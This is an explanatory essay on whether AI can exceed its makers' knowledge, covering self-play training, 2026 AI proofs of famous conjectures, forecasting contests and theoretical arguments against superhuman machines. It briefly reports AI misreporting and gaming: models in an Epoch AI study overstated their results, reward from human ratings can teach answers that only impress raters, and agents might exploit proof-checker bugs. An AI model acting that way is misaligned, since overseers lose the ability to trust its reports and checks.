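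Chess avoids this problem because the rules fix the goal, and a stronger opponent automatically creates harder positions. A proposer of tasks can make them too easy or too hard, and the solver learns nothing from either. Cai and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the chance of at least one success and one failure is 99 percent when each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, and 15 percent when each has a 2 or 98 percent chance. Some designers therefore reward the proposer for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. Liu and colleagues warn that training with several such rewards at once is often unstable.

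They argue that self-play will keep improving only if the proposer and the checker get better along with the solver, the model gains parameters or time to think, and the system keeps finding new material outside itself. They did not test whether meeting all three conditions would be enough. In their smaller experiments, stronger proposers produced tasks with more to learn, and writing a program from examples gave the solver much more to learn than the other two kinds of task. But a larger solver did not always find more structure, possibly because it began to memorize.

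### Small experiments and frontier systems

These studies used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly fairly short training, so they are better evidence of how this kind of learning works than of what the largest systems can achieve. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model. Their models also got no feedback until they had finished an answer. The researchers suggested that a model that could act, see what happened and revise its approach might discover more, and today's AI agents work this way.

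Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and cannot correct its mistakes, will complete a thousand-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 percent, it will succeed more than a third of the time. If real tasks work even roughly this way, training that only makes existing skills more reliable could let a frontier system finish long tasks that its base model would almost never finish.

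AI systems have since proved previously unproved conjectures, so they had no finished human proof to copy. Those systems combined human text, reinforcement learning, search and tools, and we can't tell from a successful proof which of these made it possible. Such proofs are also consistent with the finding that small models lose some of their rarer solutions in training.

### Fields without a checker

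Few subjects have a checker as good as the rules of chess. Even in mathematics, a program that checks only the final number will reward bad reasoning that happens to produce the right one. A checker that examines every line of a formal proof avoids this, but nothing similar exists for a history book or a legal strategy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their self-improvement approach currently works only where checking is easy.

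Developers can instead use people's ratings as the reward, as in the experiment where raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones. But this training doesn't reward improvements that raters can't see, and the model may learn to produce answers that impress them without being better.

In other fields, feedback is reliable but slow. A trial may show whether a drug works, and an election may show whether a campaign worked, but each takes months or years. AlphaGo Zero learned from about five million games in three days. No one can run five million drug trials, so a machine that learns medicine by trial and feedback will have to learn much more from each result or practise on simulations, which are only as good as the knowledge that people or machines have built into them.

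## Have machines found out things their makers did not know?

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open questions in mathematics and computer science. Neither the engineers who built the systems nor the mathematicians whose writing was used to train them knew the answers. People still contributed a good deal to most of these results. AI did less well at forecasting and at research on AI itself.

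In 2025 a group of mathematicians tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), one of the group, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial formulas can be run backwards. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof.

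### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blowup*. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that blowup can happen.

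For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u = f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force, such as stirring. The official problem statement allows a blowup, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite, under a smooth outside force. Someone can therefore choose a motion and use the equation to calculate the force it needs. The hard part is finding a motion that blows up while the force stays smooth, because the terms on the left must grow very large and still cancel almost exactly. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, spinning faster as it shrinks.

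OpenAI launched its agents on September 1, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can blow up. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution and shared each group's best ideas with the others. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof.

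GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. This check makes the result secure, but it doesn't make the proof easy to read.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars". If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years for a person working 2,000 hours a year. They wrote around 130 billion word fragments on this problem. Reading it all nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 700 years. Together, the agents are closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, a large organization of smaller minds, than to one mind much cleverer than a mathematician.

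### The dispute over credit

The idea of using an outside force came from people. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years developing it, although most experts left the force out of the equations because they expected it to make no difference. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes their strategy as repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The slower motion amplifies each ripple until the ripple dominates the flow.

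Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up this approach about a year before OpenAI's announcement. They worked with several language models, including OpenAI's, and progress was slow until August 15, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They were still making the proof readable when rumours about it reached OpenAI.

OpenAI says those rumours prompted its own effort, though it did not know then whose work they were about. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's solution used an outside force, since he knew of almost nobody else trying that approach. He had put his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project, but he did not accuse the company of using his data. He also says OpenAI first told him that it had given its model only the problem statement, and that he learned later how much a team of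 people had done.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. It points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result needs no outside force. It concedes that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) also reports OpenAI's statement that prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If that is right, the August breakthrough, which was only about three weeks old, cannot have reached the model through training.

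The dispute bears on how much the agents found out for themselves. Even by OpenAI's account, the agents could search a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved blowup for the full Navier–Stokes equations by then, so the agents cannot have copied the finished result from them.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, so the blowup comes from the fluid's own motion. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved the same for the Euler equations. All three relied heavily on AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the Euler proof human-readable and the Navier–Stokes proof only technically so. The Navier–Stokes proof follows an existing plan that experts had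 expected to work. A computer builds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. AI contributed a great deal to carrying out this plan.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that certain zeros of a function called the zeta function all lie on one line, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Let P(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards,

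|P(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. By the formula, the error should be less than about 1.1 million. Mathematicians could check the formula case by case by counting primes, but they could not show that it holds for every larger number.

AI approached the full result in stages. A member of Anthropic's staff told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it showed that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous bound of 41.6 percent. By October AI had proved a weaker statement, which Quanta Magazine covered in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions that AI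 had already shown the zeros to be at most 3/8 away from the line. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, written with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean.

Nobody could check so much code by reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how volunteers checked it in a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the vetted statement rather than a similar-looking one. Several independently written programs then checked the proof itself.

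The last step matters because Lean's own checker could contain a bug. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But he had just built a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false result, and the volunteers used it.

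Alpöge contributed much more than the question. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge began with an analogy to a simpler version of the problem, which mathematicians had solved long ago, and steered Claude towards a setting where he thought the same method might work. Claude then went well beyond him, in an area where he says he has little expertise. A written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge admits that he has not mastered the mathematics around his own proof. He works for the company that made Claude, so one of Claude's makers, broadly speaking, is now trying to learn from it.

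A human attempt, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared on the same day. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### An unfamiliar construction

On October 6 OpenAI released more than 370 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about networks in which every point must get one of k colours. Each link has a rule that pairs up the colours, so the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links.

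The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if even a few rules have to be broken. Under his conjecture, for any small fractions ε and δ, and with enough colours, it is *NP-hard* to tell a network in which some colouring obeys 1 − ε of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than δ. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.) The conjecture also affects the problem of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A standard method guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

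The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), published the text messages she sent him that night. She wrote that the proof relies on "a completely new bizarre code", meaning a redundant way of writing down information, rather than on either of the two alternatives she named. She called it "alien craziness". She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, and she still suspected that a more natural proof exists. These were first impressions, but she was unusually well placed to recognize a familiar idea.

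Other results in the same release also seem to go beyond what experts already believed. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for any operation, some table of yes-or-no answers would let a quantum computer carry it out efficiently. Most specialists expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's system proved that it is yes. The system also found a way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37 for the best earlier methods. Aaronson describes the new approach as completely different.

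People seem to have contributed less here than to the Riemann proof. According to the Quanta report that Torres summarizes, most of the October results came from a single prompt. The checking was also less complete, because only some of the results, including the Unique Games proof, had a Lean version. When Aaronson wrote, it appeared that almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. Researchers were still making progress without waiting for AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone before the rumoured proof came out.

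By late November, two companies could reach the same famous result on the same day. It concerned the *permanent*, a relative of the determinant. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that losing the minus signs makes large cases far harder to calculate. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic released a proof on November 23 and OpenAI released another later that day. Anthropic's shows that any method using only additions and multiplications needs at least

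exp(c × (ln n)^(4/3))

steps for large tables, where c is some positive constant. That equals n raised to a power that itself keeps growing, so no fixed power such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰ is enough. The best known methods take around 2^n steps, which leaves a wide gap for someone to close.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tests a different kind of knowledge. Nobody knows the answer when the forecasters commit themselves, so a model can't have read it anywhere.

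Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Metaculus scores are logarithmic. If one team gives probability p to what actually happens and the other gives q, the first team leads on that question by

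100 × ln(p / q)

A lead of 20 points is therefore like giving 61 percent to the right answer when the other team gives 50. A lead of 0.26 is like giving 50.13 percent. The best systems have caught up with a team of professionals and probably forecast better than most of the engineers who built them, but they haven't been shown to forecast better than the best people. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports a stronger result, in which AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines, which no AI had won before.

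### Where AI fell short

Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent an AI training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. Its *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

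In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but the study shows that a system can carry out a whole project competently and still not produce acceptable research.

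AI can also set a record without supplying a new idea. The curve y² = x³ − 2 passes through the point (3, 5), and the tangent there meets the curve again at a point with fractional coordinates, at x = 129/100. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many more points. The *rank* of a curve like this is the number of independent starting points needed to generate endless families of solutions. This curve has rank one. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The deeper question of whether ranks can grow without limit is still open.

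### Does success depend on being able to check?

Results are strongest in the field with the best ways to check answers, as one would expect if reliable feedback is what lets a model go beyond human examples.

| Task | What decides whether the answer is good | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated conjecture | Proof-checking software | Several famous conjectures settled |
| Forecasting | Events, weeks or months later | A tie with a professional team |
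| Inventing a training method | Costly experiments | At most 15 percent of the human gain without prior knowledge of the method |
| Open-ended AI research | The judgement of researchers | Both results rejected |

But checkability can't be the whole explanation, because anyone can measure how well a training method works, and the models still did badly at inventing one. Each measurement takes time and money, so a model gets far fewer tries than it does with a proof. Epoch AI's experiments cost thousands of dollars, while OpenAI spent millions on Navier–Stokes with a stronger model. Nobody has published a comparison with equal budgets, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the subject.

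*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He may turn out to be right, but the scores of 15 and 2 percent are evidence that this had not happened with the models Epoch AI tested.

The record may also make AI look better than it is, because companies choose what to announce. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate. Yudkowsky accepts that one could once ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for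 it. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. That is a good answer to the objection about easy problems, but it doesn't provide a success rate.

A checker can also confirm that a theorem is true without giving anyone a reason they can follow. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He did not expect the answer itself to transform weather forecasting, and saw more value in using the problem to prepare the next round of progress. The October proof of the weaker Riemann statement is at least one encouraging case so far, because human experts have unpacked it. One mathematician told Quanta that its implications were "staggering".

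### Does it count if people were in charge?

Observers have not agreed on whom to credit. Quanta Magazine credited AI in its headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, and OpenAI's mathematicians in the line below. Scientific American credited the company in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

A professor who suggests a problem to a student has not proved the student's theorem. Choosing the target, paying for the computers and encouraging the agents to try different approaches are similar contributions. The case is different if the person directing the machine already has the key idea, which is why Turing thought it was cheating to lead a learning machine to a result planned in advance. By that standard, the machine deserves credit for the new code in the Unique Games proof, as far as anyone has been able to tell. Elkies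 deserves credit for the technique behind the elliptic-curve records. Credit for the Riemann proof is shared, because Alpöge supplied the analogy and Claude found most of the route.

There is some evidence that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude had already failed when a colleague simply told it to try the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's agents did not solve it when the company assigned them all the open Millennium problems in September. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the models differed and OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes partway through. But nobody has shown that a machine working without an expert would have found the proof. The October results are better evidence of what machines can do with little help, even though the most famous theorem among them is less well known than the Riemann hypothesis.

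*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling his own work with AI "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits in a way he may not have intended, because Deep Blue also relied on help from grandmasters and engineers, yet few people concluded that it was no better at chess than its makers. In mathematics, however, people still take part during the work, so a proof like Alpöge's shows that a person and a machine together can surpass what either had managed alone.

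## Do theorems about computation rule out superhuman machines?

No known theorem shows that machines must stop at the human level, although several people have believed they had found one. Machines do have some mathematical limits that no amount of computing power will remove. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, distinguishes between sceptical arguments that no computer could do a task, that it would take too long, and that no machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data.

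### Truths a machine cannot prove

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argues in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that the human mind can do something no computer can. His argument relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Imagine a machine that proves statements of arithmetic by applying fixed rules to fixed starting assumptions. Gödel found a way to represent statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also describe what the machine will prove. For any such machine, he could then construct a statement that amounts to:

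This machine will never prove this sentence.

If the machine proved the sentence, it could also confirm that it had done so, which would contradict the sentence. A *consistent* machine, one that never contradicts itself, will therefore never prove the sentence. This is what the sentence states, so the sentence is true.

Lucas points out that a person can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true, while the machine cannot prove it. An engineer could add the sentence to the machine's assumptions, but the result would be a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences automatically has one it can never prove. Lucas concludes that no machine can do everything a mind can.

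The argument depends on knowing that the machine is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can usually prove that conditional statement itself. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If human mathematical reasoning follows such a system, people can't prove that their own reasoning is consistent either. Intuitions about consistency can also be wrong. The original, informal theory of sets seemed obvious until mathematicians found contradictions in it.

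Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, and that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all. He may be right that we have to assume this, but the assumption could still be false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* also describes a practical objection by the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, who noted that nobody can write down a machine's Gödel sentence without understanding the machine's rules very well. A machine that matched all of human arithmetic might be too complicated for anyone to do this. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help.

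People seem to have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this is hardly evidence that they are more intelligent than Lucas.

Turing had discussed the objection in 1950. He thought each success of this kind would be a "petty triumph" over one machine, not over all machines at once, and that people often give wrong answers too. Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He admitted that the question the machine can't answer is a "niggling" one, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. He also allowed that engineers might one day build something complicated enough to get the Gödel question right, but he would call it a mind and no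 longer a machine. So even if Lucas is right, people could still build an intellect greater than their own.

### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that a system of rules, F, captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is *sound*, meaning that whatever she proves is true, so F must be sound. Let F′ be F plus the assumption that she is F. She can see that F′ is also sound and that its Gödel sentence is therefore true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, even though F′ is supposed to include everything she can work out. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such F exists.

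A contradiction shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. Chalmers blamed the assumption that she knows her own reasoning to be sound, arguing that it leads to a contradiction by itself. The history of mathematics also counts against it. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody noticed the mistake in it until Percy Heawood did 11 years later.

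Penrose answered that such errors don't matter because mathematicians can correct them, and that only the truths they consider "unassailable" have to be sound. His critics found this too vague, since it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are unassailable and which only seem to be.

Gödel concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. His theorem does not exclude the second possibility, although, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected it.

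### Problems that no program can solve

In 1936 Turing proved a related limit on programs. No program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to predict whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite of what H predicts. If we give D its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

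There is no evidence that people can solve the halting problem either. A program could check Riemann's formula for the number of primes up to 2,657, then up to 2,658 and so on, and stop if the formula ever fails. For 167 years nobody knew whether this program would stop, because nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof that Alpöge wrote with Claude, which volunteers checked in Lean in November 2026, implies that the program will run forever. Turing's theorem did not prevent this proof, because it only rules out a single method that works for every program.

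Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives a reason to expect people and machines to share this limit. According to the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, an idealized computer with enough time and memory can compute anything that any physical system can. The thesis isn't a theorem, but known physics supports it. A quantum computer could simulate any system that obeys quantum mechanics, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps much more slowly. If the brain is a physical system, the thesis applies to it.

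Penrose has to reject this thesis. He suggests that consciousness depends on undiscovered laws of physics and on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Critics doubt that such processes could have much effect in an organ as warm as the brain. Even if Penrose were right about the physics, engineers might eventually build machines that use it too.

### An accurate machine that people trust

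According to a newer theorem, people can solve a problem that a certain kind of AI system can't. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, consider a system that examines a program and answers "always stops", "does not always stop" or "don't know". They call the system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, and *trusted* if people assume it is accurate.

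In the simplest case, we write a program G that takes a program P and uses the system to check whether P always stops. If the answer is yes, G runs P on P's own text and then returns a result different from P's. If the system gives any other answer, G stops at once. As long as the system is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that always stop.

The system can never answer that G always stops. If it did, then G, when given its own text, would have to return a result different from the one it returns, which is impossible. An accurate system must therefore answer "don't know", but anyone who trusts its accuracy can prove in a few lines that G always stops.

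Panigrahy and Sharan define human-level reasoning as solving every problem that a person can provably solve. A system could fail this test because of a single exception and still outperform everyone on almost all other programs. The person's advantage comes from judging the system from outside, and a second AI system that trusted the first could give the same short proof. Panigrahy and Sharan say that, unlike Lucas and Penrose, they are not trying to separate people from all machines. The theorem doesn't apply to systems that are sometimes wrong, as today's language models are. Panigrahy and Sharan do prove a similar result for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities.

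### Problems with too many cases

A computer may be able to solve a problem in principle but need longer than anyone could wait. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that this kind of difficulty, which has an exact definition, is a better guide to what AI can and cannot do than intuitions about intelligence.

Suppose a school's timetable depends on n yes-or-no decisions, and we look for a timetable that meets all the requirements by trying all 2ⁿ combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second needs about one second for 30 decisions and about 37 years for 60. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more decisions in the same time, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

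Finding a combination that meets an arbitrary list of requirements is NP-hard. Some methods are cleverer than trying every combination, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though they have not proved it.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) uses the limits of computation as one of six arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He notes that even exponential growth in computing power is not enough for problems whose difficulty grows faster, and that no amount of computing power will solve the halting problem. He accepts that AI often gets around such obstacles with *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually work, but argues that there are fundamental limits on how good these can be.

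Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only the singularity, in the sense of exponential growth through repeated self-redesign.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to all six arguments. On computational limits, he agreed that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but argued convincingly that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He was less convincing when he suggested that quantum computers, or kinds of machine not yet discovered, would avoid most of the other limits. Quantum computers are much faster at some tasks, but nobody has shown that they can solve NP-hard problems quickly, and they can't solve the halting problem at all.

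The two also disagreed about diminishing returns. Walsh noted that if each improvement is half as large as the one before, a machine could improve forever without more than doubling its intelligence:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Yampolskiy answered that shrinking improvements can also add up without limit, as in

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This is true, but the sum grows so slowly that it is only about 14 after a million terms. Neither series comes from measurements of AI, so we can't use them to predict which kind of progress to expect.

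Walsh argued that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy thought a dog might learn to play a decent game if someone could train it for thousands of years, but he admitted that nobody can test this. Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Yampolskiy called this probably the strongest of the six objections, but replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research.

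### Hard problems in practice

NP-hardness is a weaker guide to everyday performance than it may seem. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that examines arguments like Walsh's, stresses that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. People rarely need an exact answer or a method that works quickly on even the hardest cases.

Suppose a travelling salesman wants the shortest route that visits 20 cities and returns home. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and the general problem is NP-hard. Yet computers have found the exact shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. Planning software can solve logical problems with millions of yes-or-no variables, although trying every combination would be impractical with only 100 variables.

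The same is true of chess. Deep Blue could not examine every possible continuation, but it only had to find better moves than Kasparov did. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that hard problems will always leave work for people, yet he gave chess and Go as examples of AI's success. The essay criticizes him for this because both games are hard in the sense he meant.

Approximation has limits too. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which has a Lean version, extended the list of approximation guarantees that are NP-hard to improve. But a guarantee has to hold in every case, and a program can still do much better than that on the cases that come up in practice.

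People have no known way around these limits either. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's observation that if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, this plausibly limits brains as well as computers. To surpass us, he says, machines would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" we got from evolution.

### Learning to behave like a person

Another argument is that although a program could behave like a person, no one could find such a program by machine learning. A team led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij presented this claim as a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect data on situations and what people did in them. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

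The goal is a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds as a person might slightly more often than chance. If 4 of the 16 possible responses to each situation are human-like, a random guess succeeds 25 percent of the time, and the program has to do a little better. In general, its chance of giving a human-like response must be at least

h/b + ε(n)

Here b is the number of possible responses, h is the number that are human-like, and n is the length of a situation's description. The required margin, ε(n), may shrink as situations become more complicated, but not exponentially fast. The learning method needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

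The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. Given examples that each pair a string of bits with one further bit, the task is to tell whether a short program can predict the further bit perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. This is hard even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Anyone with a fast learning method of the kind Dr. Ingenia wants could easily tell whether a perfect short program exists. They would train a program on the examples and test it on new ones. If it beat chance, a perfect short program would have to exist. The method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They predict that any AI made in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like in loose tests but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations.

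Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies the step that fails. The examples in Hirahara's puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer could generate efficiently, so a method that solves the puzzle must be able to learn all such patterns. Dr. Ingenia only needs to learn the patterns in human behaviour, which a method could do without being able to solve the puzzle. If the examples can be about anything, the theorem shows only that some patterns are hard to learn, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s.

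The proof does not depend on the data being about people. Guerzhoy notes that we could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" in the same way that no machine can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

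The proof covers only data that a computer could generate efficiently, and van Rooij and colleagues attach some importance to this limit. Such data can still be quite unlike human behaviour, such as the output of cryptographic functions designed to be practically impossible to reverse.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and nobody has done this. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A proof would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the assumptions that a learner starts with. As with the No Free Lunch theorems, a limit on learning every possible pattern need not apply to a learner suited to the patterns that actually occur. Networks designed for images learn from photographs more easily because their design suits the structure of natural images.

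Some human behaviour really is unpredictable, and a defender might point to that instead, but it doesn't show that machines are at a disadvantage. If someone encrypts messages by hand with a secret random key, no machine could learn to predict the result without the key, and neither could another person.

Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour is hard to learn, not to have shown that it is easy. The critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply.

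Evolution poses a problem for their broader claim that creating human-like minds is intractable, because it produced human minds by a physical process. In his taxonomy of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy says that if the task is that hard, either human intelligence was an exponentially unlikely accident or the problems computer scientists believe to be hard are actually easy. This doesn't refute the theorem about learning, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour. Children do learn from such examples, but with the help of inherited brain structure.

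Even if the theorem were repaired, it would apply only to machines that behave like people. A machine can surpass people without resembling them, as AlphaZero did at chess, which it learned without studying human games.

### Where a shared limit would matter

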